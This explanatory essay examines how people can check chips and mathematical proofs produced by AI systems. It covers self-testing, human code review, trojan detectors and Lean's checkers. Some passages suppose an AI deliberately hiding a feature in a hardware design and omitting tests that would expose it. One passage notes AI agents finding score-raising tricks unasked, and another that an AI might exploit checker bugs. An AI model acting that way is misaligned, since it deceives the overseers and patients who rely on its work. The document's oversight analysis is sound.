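Suppose the pump's specification requires the motor to stop "once the set dose has been delivered". A designer might count all the fluid that leaves the pump. But the first few millilitres only fill the tube, so a patient would get less than the doctor ordered. A second engineer who knows how nurses set up a pump might write a test that measures what reaches the vein, and the design would fail it. If one AI system writes both the design and the test, and makes the designer's mistake, the test will measure what leaves the pump and the design will pass.

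Suppose the specification has 1,000 requirements, and that a designer and a tester each misread 1 percent of them, independently. The designer gets ten wrong. The tester has a 1 percent chance of misreading each of those ten, so on average only 0.1 of them gets past the tests. If the tests repeat the designer's reading, all ten get through. Real people's mistakes aren't fully independent, since a badly written requirement will confuse most readers, so a second reader reduces errors by less than a factor of a hundred.

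More tests and better tools don't help with this. Architect Labs used commercial verification software alongside its own formal engine, and software can correctly calculate whether a design has a stated property. But the AI system also generated the formal proofs, from the same specification and with the same understanding of it. A proof about fluid leaving the pump would be valid but would miss the problem.

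An AI system's tests of its own design still catch many mistakes. If the system understands a requirement but makes a slip in the code, as VerCore's agent did with the jump, its tests will often reveal the slip. They can miss an error if they share the system's misunderstanding of a requirement, or if the system forgot the requirement. A system that deliberately hid a feature in the design would also have no reason to write a test that exposed it.

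People can restore some independence by writing the tests themselves. Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to move verification work to the start of a project, so that the agent receives an integration test, a test of the whole design, before it writes the code. The pump's engineers could do this without reading any of the blueprint. They would spend their time writing down what a correctly dosed patient receives instead of reading for 500 hours.

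Some projects divide the work between different AI models. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. In one arrangement, a GPT model or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated design and review while a Qwen model did the implementation. The recorded checks included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA versions and four runs on a physical board. Different models may make different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text may misread a specification in the same way. A run on a physical board doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the specification, but someone still has to decide whether the output is right.

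### OpenAI's changes to Jalapeño and AMD's chips

Engineers can check an AI system's work more easily when it improves a circuit that already works, because they can compare the new circuit with the old one, which they already trust. OpenAI has used its models this way on its own chip and on AMD's.

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its chip for running trained AI models. OpenAI says the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, and that AI models sped up "parts of" the process. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. Unlike VerCore and Redwood, Jalapeño has been manufactured. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the manufacturing process as one from TSMC, the large Taiwanese chipmaker.

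The models worked mostly on arithmetic circuits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company took components that people had already optimised and let a model search for improvements, as quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports the figures. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes shrank the logic in Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13 percent and in its matrix unit by about 10 percent, and says it confirmed the improvements while testing the finished chips.

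Multipliers are among the easiest circuits to check, because everyone agrees on what the answer should be. A multiplier for two 8-bit whole numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so engineers can try all of them. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 quintillion possible pairs, far too many to try, so engineers would need a proof that the new circuit gives the same answers as the old one.

Measurements of the whole chip are less useful for judging how much the AI models' changes contributed. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the comparison systems when running three publicly available AI models. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production. The figures compare Jalapeño with other companies' hardware and don't isolate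 the effect of those changes.

OpenAI's models rewrote the hardware code of important blocks in a flagship AMD graphics chip. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 percent in PPA (power, performance and area) on designs that AMD had already optimised heavily. The 14 percent is the best result for individual blocks, although the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, makes it sound like a gain for the whole chip. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. AMD also validated changes to blocks in its next flagship CPU, with improvements below 10 percent.

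According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's models used design software from Synopsys, an established supplier, to check that the rewritten code still did what the original did. This is stronger than Redwood's arrangement in one important respect, because AMD's engineers wrote the original code and a third company wrote the comparison software. If a model misunderstood what a block was for, the comparison could still show that its version behaved differently.

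However, the comparison is reliable only if it is set up correctly. Engineers may tell such software to ignore certain inputs or operating modes, and it would then miss any differences in those. Since the models operated the software, AMD's engineers would have good reason to inspect the settings and rerun the comparison themselves, which takes much less effort than understanding the rewrite. 凤凰网 doesn't describe what AMD checked in the graphics chip before sending it to the factory, but AMD does test such chips extensively. For another GPU, the MI455X, it ran software on the design well before the chip existed, using emulators, which are machines that imitate a chip's logic, according to Synopsys (2026), which sells emulators.

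AI models may soon operate more of these tools. OpenAI and Synopsys are training one, GPT-Synopsys, to do so, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

In OpenAI's own tests, five models worked on two small open-source RISC-V cores, in a total of 9,881 scored runs. In some tasks the models improved an existing core, and in others they designed one from a written specification. They scored higher when starting from the specification, even though designing a processor from nothing should be harder. OpenAI notes that a model starting afresh could leave out some additional instructions, or features such as performance counters, which record how the processor is being used. A core with less in it is easier to make small and fast. Comparing it with a complete original would expose the missing features.

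### Thompson's circuit and Princeton's radio chips

AMD's engineers could in principle study a rewritten block until they understood it. Some designs work even though the people who made them can't explain how.

The best-known example is from 1996 and is described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson used 100 logic cells in one corner of an FPGA, without a clock, the regular signal that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step. A program generated 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the chip and scored how well it separated the tones. It then bred new configurations from the better ones, with random changes, and repeated the process. After about 5,000 generations, the circuit could reliably tell the tones apart.

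Thompson could confirm that the circuit worked, and could find out which cells mattered by fixing them at constant values. Most of the 100 cells had no effect, but a few affected the result even though no path of connections led from them to the output. They were apparently influencing the others through physical effects that a digital circuit diagram leaves out. The circuit had passed its tests on one small area of one chip in one laboratory. It worked less well when Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip, and it was reliable only within a limited range of temperatures.

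Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), but not how it measured time. The circuit settled on the right answer almost immediately after a pulse ended, yet they could detect no activity in it during the pulse. They had more success changing the test. In later experiments, they scored candidate circuits on several chips under different conditions and evolved one that kept working when the conditions changed.

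In a more recent case, Karahan and colleagues described radio chips from Princeton University in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Radio chips contain small metal structures that guide and combine signals. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust the dimensions, but Karahan and colleagues let an algorithm choose almost any pattern of metal on a grid. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or empty, would allow 2²⁵⁶ patterns, far too many to simulate one by one. So they trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would handle signals, and its predictions were quick enough that searching for patterns that met their targets took minutes.

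The resulting shapes look random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said people cannot really understand them. He also warned that the method can produce faulty arrangements that a human designer has to correct.

But the engineers could check the designs without relying on the neural network. Conventional simulation software can calculate from the laws of electromagnetism how any shape will behave, and the team also had chips made and measured them. They could confirm how the structures performed at the frequencies they tested, though they couldn't give a simple reason why one pattern worked and a similar one didn't.

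The Princeton engineers have better grounds for confidence than Thompson had, because established physics predicts what their structures should do. Their structures are also easier to check than a processor. A piece of metal has no program or stored commands, so an earlier instruction can't change how it responds. Measuring it across the relevant frequencies therefore covers most of what it can do as part of a radio.

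## Can human reviewers find a hidden feature in a hardware blueprint?

Reviewers can sometimes find a hidden feature. In a 2018 competition, 54 teams searched chip designs for security flaws and found about half of those the organisers had planted in the main design. Those teams knew there were flaws to find, whereas the six engineers with the infusion pump's blueprint don't know whether it hides anything. They also can't settle the question by measuring the finished chip, as the Princeton engineers could with their radio structures.

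### 54 teams and 31 bugs

Dessouky and colleagues from two universities and Intel ran the competition, Hack@DAC. Seven teams came from chip companies and 47 from universities. In the first phase, the teams had two months to work remotely on Pulpino, a publicly available design for a small RISC-V chip. The final, held over eight hours at an engineering conference, used a more complex design called PULPissimo.

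The organisers added security features, such as password locks, to both designs and then planted bugs. They gave the teams three security goals and a description of what an attacker could do. One goal was that an ordinary program must never gain more privileges than it is supposed to have. For each bug, a team had to report where it was in the code, what harm it could cause and how to fix it.

Teams could use any method they liked, and most ended up reading the code and simulating it. Dessouky and colleagues describe reading as the most accessible method. It takes less expertise than formal verification, which matters when time is short. One team tried an open-source proof tool and reported little success. Some teams tried verification techniques from their own organisations, also had little success, and went back to reading. Another team ran its own programs on the processor to see whether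 they could reach memory that should have been off limits.

The researchers then tried two commercial formal verification techniques themselves. They list 31 bugs in PULPissimo and mark which methods caught each one. Reading and simulation caught 19. The stronger formal technique caught 15, including all six that the other one caught. Only eight bugs were caught both by reading and simulation and by the formal techniques, so all the methods together caught 26 and missed five. Reading and simulation caught 11 bugs that the formal techniques missed, which is a good reason to keep human readers even on a project with excellent tools.

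Ten of the 31 bugs were already in PULPissimo, and the organisers didn't know about them until competitors reported them. This is the most encouraging result for human review, because people found real faults in a published design with no list to work from. But these ten were counted only because somebody found them, so nobody knows how many others remain.

The planted bugs give a fairer measure, since the organisers knew how many there were. The teams caught 10 of 21. The stronger formal technique caught nine, and the two approaches together caught 16. (The paper's text credits one team with two bugs that its table marks as missed, one of them planted. If the text is right, the competitors caught 21 of the 31 bugs and 11 of the 21 planted ones.)

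This is the combined score of all the teams that worked on the design. Dessouky and colleagues mention only two bugs that most teams detected, so a typical team probably caught far fewer than ten. The pump's engineers are one team, so a typical team's score is the better comparison for them.

On the other hand, the competitors may have been short of time. According to the paper, the competition lasted three months, but the 31 bugs are in PULPissimo, the design from the eight-hour final. With a few weeks to study it, the same people might well have found more.

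### Known mistakes and deliberate concealment

Dessouky and colleagues describe their results as a best case, partly because PULPissimo is simpler than a high-end commercial chip, so its bugs should be easier to detect. They also already knew what each bug was when they tried the formal techniques, so they could try to write a property to catch it. Even then, they managed to write suitable properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs. Engineers on a real project would have to think of the right property without knowing about the bug.

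The human readers also had an easier task than usual, because they knew the organisers had planted bugs and because the design contained dozens of them. Several teams started with the parts that mattered most for security, as Dessouky and colleagues recommend. That is a sensible approach for an eight-hour review, but it leaves much of the chip unread.

The choice of bugs matters even more for the pump. The organisers wanted realistic bugs, so they based some on the public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities and others on mistakes that hardware security specialists had found and fixed before production. The bugs are realistic, but they are all based on flaws that somebody had already found, so the test can't show how well reviewers would find kinds of flaws they have always missed.

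The originals were also mostly accidents, whereas someone who puts a hardware trojan into a chip wants reviewers to miss it. The competition is therefore a reasonable guide to how well people find ordinary mistakes in hardware code, and perhaps to how well they would find an AI system's, if those resemble people's. Ten out of 21 is probably too optimistic for a feature that somebody meant to hide, though nobody knows by how much.

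### One sentence of instructions

Reviewers often miss a flaw because they are looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a 160-line change to a web service. Most were software engineers, and 71 percent had at least three years of professional experience. The change contained two well-known security flaws. Two security engineers had reviewed it beforehand without being told about the flaws, and each found both.

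The researchers told 33 participants only to take the review seriously. One of them (3 percent) found the first flaw, and seven (21 percent) found the second. The researchers told the other 117 participants that they were interested in security issues. In this group, about 46 percent found the first flaw and 62 percent found the second.

Some of the 117 also received a security checklist, with either 22 items or only the seven relevant to the code. Both versions pointed towards the two flaws, but neither made a significant difference, even though one sentence of instructions had helped a great deal. About half the participants still missed the first flaw when they had the checklist.

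People who had received no security instructions gave Braz and colleagues several reasons for missing the flaws. Some had concentrated on other things, such as the code's readability, and some didn't know enough about security. Three said finding the second flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Any team that divides up its work risks people leaving a check to someone else. Each of the pump's engineers could assume that one of the other five was looking for hidden features.

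In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues told developers who had missed a flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and asked them to reconsider their review. A significant share then found the flaw, so these developers had already been able to recognise it when they missed it.

Subtler encouragement doesn't seem to work as well. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes how researchers tried to make 124 freelance developers think of themselves in one of three roles before reviewing code. This didn't significantly change their reviews. The developers paid attention to security only intermittently, and different people noticed different things.

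Suppose the pump's blueprint has a flaw that is as easy to notice as the first one in Braz and colleagues' experiment, and that all six engineers are looking for security problems. If they split the code between them, only one reads the faulty part, and the chance of finding the flaw is 46 percent. If all six read everything and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is almost 98 percent, but each engineer has to read for 500 hours instead of about 83.

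Even the 98 percent estimate is optimistic, because people with similar training tend to lack the same knowledge and so tend to miss the same flaws. The participants also had to read only 160 lines, while the pump's design has 100,000, and they were looking for flaws that security specialists know well.

### Searching for something that is almost never there

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this with a visual search task. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that participants detected about 93 percent of the targets when half the trials contained one, but only about 70 percent when 1 percent of trials did. The targets were no harder to see when they were rare.

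Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, explains it with two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and the other is how long the person searches before giving up. Earlier research has consistently found that people remain about as good at telling targets from other objects when targets are rare. But they demand more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more and usually raise fewer false alarms. If the same thing happens in code review, an engineer could look straight at a suspicious line, feel slightly uneasy about it and move on.

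Experts, too, are more likely to miss what they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast cancer screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their normal work than in that session.

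People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. This makes breast cancer screening hard, since only three or four women in every thousand screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found the same effect in airport security officers looking for targets and in drivers watching for hazards on the road.

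Researchers have had trouble reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. The researchers inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people after each trial whether they had been right. The closest equivalent for the pump's engineers might be a practice session on a design full of planted bugs, like the one at Hack@DAC.

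Some experiments haven't found the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports one in which rare lesions weren't missed more often than common ones, even by novices. The researchers suggest their task may have been too easy.

Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, this shift was smaller or disappeared, probably because feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. Chip reviewers seldom learn what they missed, which might protect them from the effect. But an engineer who has never come across a hardware trojan in twenty years of work already knows that they are rare, so the lack of feedback may not help.

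The people in these experiments weren't reading code. Spotting a tumour in an image is mostly recognition, while a code reviewer has to work out what a line does and whether it should be there. The percentages therefore don't transfer to code review, but the general pattern probably does, because Braz and colleagues found that people caught far more flaws in the same code once they had a reason to expect some.

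If reviewers miss more problems when problems are rare, more reliable AI systems would make human review less reliable. An engineer who finds a serious mistake in every second blueprint stays alert, but after two hundred blueprints without one, the same engineer will struggle to believe that the next contains anything and will be more likely to miss a hidden feature if there is one.

### A comparison needs something to compare with

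Reviewers don't need to recognise a suspicious feature if they can compare the design with one they trust. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and partner institutions detected 37 of 40 changes by comparing microscope images of chips with the layouts.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) made this a blind test. They couldn't alter finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, made ten small changes to each of the four layouts instead. The rest of the team then looked for differences between the layouts and the chips without knowing what Moos had changed or where.

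The four chips came from successive generations of manufacturing technology, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, each with smaller circuits than the last. The team found all 30 changes on the three older chips and seven of the ten on the 28-nanometre chip. Puschner thinks the results justify "cautious optimism". The researchers expect to get better results with better microscopes, better software and cleaner rooms, because a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

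The algorithm also raised 517 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small building blocks that carry out logical operations, according to slides by Puschner and colleagues. The university reasonably calls this a very good rate, at roughly one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. But the algorithm flagged only 37 real changes, so a person going through the alarms would find that about one in 15 was real. On the 28-nanometre chip, seven alarms were real and 360 were false.

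A real inspection would be worse, because an attacker might have made only one change. With an average of about 130 false alarms per chip, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would then be real. The reviewer would be looking for a target about as rare as the rarest in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment. The task may be easier than the one in that experiment, though, because the reviewer can compare the two versions of a cell side by side and take another image if there is dust on the first.

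The method is practical for important chips. Imaging each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and running the algorithm took another two to five. This is far less than the 500 hours one engineer would need to read the pump's code.

However, Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is "benign and free of backdoors", and that an attacker could act only in the factory or during transport. Their slides describe every other step as "Trojan free". This assumption is sensible for a company that designed its own chip and sent the layout to a factory abroad, but the pump's engineers are unsure about the layout itself, so the study doesn't answer their question.

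Some of the AI-designed chips had a trusted reference at an earlier stage. AMD's engineers could compare a rewritten block with their own original code, and Verkor's agent could compare its processor with an independent simulator. Suppose the medical supplier also has an older pump chip, designed by people and used in hospitals for ten years. The engineers could run both chips on the same commands and look for differences. This would be a strong check of the functions the two chips share. But the supplier ordered a new chip because it wanted new functions, and the old chip can't show how those should behave. The engineers would have to decide for themselves whether each difference was an improvement, a mistake or a hidden feature.

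Reviewers would also have to check the reference itself. PULPissimo, a published design, had at least ten security bugs that nobody had reported to the organisers. A company that used it as a trusted reference would have missed those bugs in any new chip that shared them.

### What AI detectors score on their own test sets

Several groups have tried to detect trojans without a reference by training AI systems on labelled examples. One of the most accurate systems is *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), built at New York University. It uses a language model trained on hardware code to turn each module, and each line in it, into a list of numbers that roughly represents what the code does. A smaller program then learns from the labelled examples which numbers tend to occur with trojans.

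The researchers needed far more examples than anyone had collected. They took about 4,000 clean designs from public code and teaching materials and had GPT-4.1 write four trojaned versions of each. They removed comments and variable names that revealed the trojans, then trained TrojanLoC on 80 percent of the resulting set and tested it on the rest, which included 4,407 modules.

TrojanLoC detected trojaned modules with an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged modules that have a trojan, with recall, the share of trojaned modules that the detector flags. For picking out individual lines, the score was up to 0.93, averaged over clean and trojaned lines.

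These scores are high partly because about 80 percent of the modules had a trojan. A program that called every module trojaned would score 0.89. TrojanLoC does clearly better, but with precision and recall both at 0.99, it would still wrongly flag about 4 percent of clean modules.

For the pump's design, with 300 modules and a trojan in one, that would mean about 12 false alarms along with the real one, so the engineers could read 13 modules carefully instead of skimming 300. Xiao and colleagues also found that trojan lines consistently ranked among the most suspicious 3 to 5 percent. At 200 lines an hour, one engineer could read that share of the pump's code in 15 to 25 hours.

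All of this depends on the scores holding up on a design that is new to TrojanLoC and comes from a different source. There are several reasons to doubt that they would.

GPT-4.1 wrote all the trojans, in both the training examples and the test. Xiao and colleagues instructed it in a way meant to ensure that each trojan showed clear malicious patterns. A detector can do very well on the test by learning how GPT-4.1 writes trojans on request. The test doesn't show how well the detector would find a trojan by a different author, or an accidental hidden feature such as a forgotten test mode.

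The detector might even have learned to rely on the style of AI-written code, if that style is recognisable. The clean designs came from public sources and were presumably written mostly by people, while GPT-4.1 had edited every trojaned version. Removing comments and suspicious names wouldn't entirely remove this clue. An AI system wrote every line of the pump's blueprint, so the clue would either be useless there or make the detector flag code throughout the design.

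The test designs were also small, with modules averaging about 110 lines. Xiao and colleagues kept only designs with a single top-level module, partly so that they could label the lines unambiguously. A complete chip has hundreds of modules that affect one another, so high scores on isolated modules don't show that the detector can follow interactions between modules.

Older detectors can do badly on unfamiliar designs. Xiao and colleagues ran one from 2021 on their test set. It couldn't process 14 percent of the designs and was right on only 27 percent of the rest, far worse than calling every design trojaned. Another couldn't process 21 percent and was right on 80 percent of the rest, about what calling every design trojaned would achieve. The researchers blame the way these detectors convert code into graphs, and they may be right. But they were testing competitors to their own system,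 TrojanLoC, so the comparison would be more convincing if another group repeated it and also tried TrojanLoC on a test set the researchers hadn't made.

When Xiao and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o whether each module contained a trojan, its F1 score was 0.96, close to that of the specialised system. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that was already old by 2026, so its score suggests that the trojans in this test set weren't especially hard to notice.

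Public test sets have another weakness. AI models may have been trained on them, and can then score well from memory. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reports that nearly all the material in standard tests of writing hardware code had leaked into the training data of most commercial models. It recommends private test sets that keep changing. All three authors also worked on TrojanLoC, and their review repeats its 99 percent score without applying this concern to it. The clean designs behind TrojanLoC's test set are also public, so the language models it uses may have been trained on some of them.

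On a real chip, it is hard to know the right answer. In their survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) list reliable ground truth, meaning examples with known correct answers, among the field's unsolved problems. They also had AI agents examine one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator. The agents identified a possible weakness and wrote tests for it, and simulation showed the suspected behaviour in 30 of 31 attempts.

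Hasan and colleagues still couldn't say whether the accelerator was insecure. The behaviour the agents found was real, but it might be harmless if another part of the chip controlled which requests reached the module. That depends on how a manufacturer uses the design, so someone who knows the whole chip and its purpose would have to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw.

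## Can mathematical proof replace reading?

Human reviewers and AI detectors can miss a hidden feature. A proof that the infusion pump's chip does exactly what it should would cover every case, including those nobody thought to check, and the six engineers wouldn't have to read 100,000 lines of code. Mathematicians already rely on proofs this way. In November 2026, they accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for anyone to read.

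### How a small program checks a long proof

Every step in a formal proof must follow from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). People could check the steps by hand in theory, but there are so many that they generally use a computer.

The claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number has a short proof. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. Their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m), and that is also twice a whole number. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. The check doesn't depend on why anyone tried these steps, or on whether a person or an AI system chose them.

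In Lean, the proof language most popular with mathematicians, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Much larger programs help people write the proofs, and AI systems now write them too. Nobody has to trust any of these, because the kernel checks every step. People still have to examine the statement being proved, the assumptions the proof uses, and the kernel.

Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A statement that is weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

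An expert can spot the mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. It calls the fact that Axiom's system managed to prove the statement the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

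A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Even if the Lean code proves the right theorem, it may use a different argument from the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. The Lean proof establishes the theorem by itself, but it is no evidence that the written argument works. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result concerns all possible texts,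 so it is weak evidence that the pump's engineers will struggle to translate their English specification, a single short document that its authors can clarify.

The assumptions are much easier to check. Lean can list every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms.

### A false proof that passed

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

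Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof was invalid and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. He says it also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug, but the week-old copy that accepted the disproof had a different one. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the report.

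Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. But two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and that nanoda caught every one Selsam found. Selsam was deliberately looking for errors, so the results don't quite answer Paulson, but they do suggest that a current second checker would stop many false proofs.

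A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. Con-leche, a new checker, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche into a runnable program could still have bugs. Breitner made a second version, con-ron, in another language because the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

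Part of the worry was that an AI system might look for a bug in the checker instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen any AI agent try this without being told to. But Anthropic's nine research agents found, without being asked, tricks for raising their score, so having the better checkers ready seems wise.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

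The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is exactly ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). At 200 lines an hour, the pace assumed for the pump's code, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

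The statement was short. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof. Number theorists therefore had time to examine it, and neither Alpöge nor Claude chose its wording.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The mathematicians Rubinstein and Sutherland published their own detailed checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), respectively.

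| What could have been wrong | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is not really the Riemann hypothesis | Two independent programs compared it with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| The files are broken or incomplete | Dozens of people compiled the whole library | No errors |
| The proof uses an extra assumption | Rubinstein and Sutherland listed its axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones |
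| Someone altered the library underneath it | Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| A step is invalid | Lean's kernel went through all 175,187 files again | It accepted every file |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Several other checkers, including nanoda and con-leche, went through the proof | They accepted it |
| Malicious code in the files interferes with the checking | The communities ran the checkers on an exported copy with no code that could run | The checkers accepted it |

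Nanoda took about 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche took just over three. (The con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time couldn't process one construction in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche.)

AI was also involved in the checking, since Claude had written con-leche and both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But people had written Lean's official kernel and nanoda, and Rubinstein and Sutherland published what others need to rerun the checks. If nobody else had been able to repeat the work, the use of AI would have been a serious weakness, much like an AI system testing its own chip. Sutherland estimates that rerunning the checks takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have but well within a university's reach.

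On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. By the next day, Rubinstein's team had compiled it, checked its axioms and statements, and run it through six checkers, all of which accepted it. Two of the checkers were variants of Lean's own kernel.

### Mathematicians trust the proof but don't yet understand it

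Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge estimated such a paper would be about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary, and the shorter version soon supported this guess.

Mathematicians quickly worked out the overall plan. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The first part uses arithmetic to put an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers. The second part shows that a zero to the right of the line where the real part is ½ would contradict that limit. Since the zeros are symmetric about the line, none can lie to the left either.

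The difficulty lies in the first part, which people understand much less well. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the missing part is an account that a person can follow.

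At 200 lines an hour, someone could read the 76,000-line version in 380 hours, less time than the pump's code would take. But that version is written to be compact, and the readable version has about 300,000 lines. Checking that each line follows from earlier ones is also a poor way to learn why the proof works, and the kernel has already done that check.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It considers Anthropic's proof historic but is withholding the money until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). This condition is reasonable for a prize meant to advance mathematics, but a hospital buying a pump needs a sound proof more than an enlightening one.

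### Proving that two circuits behave alike

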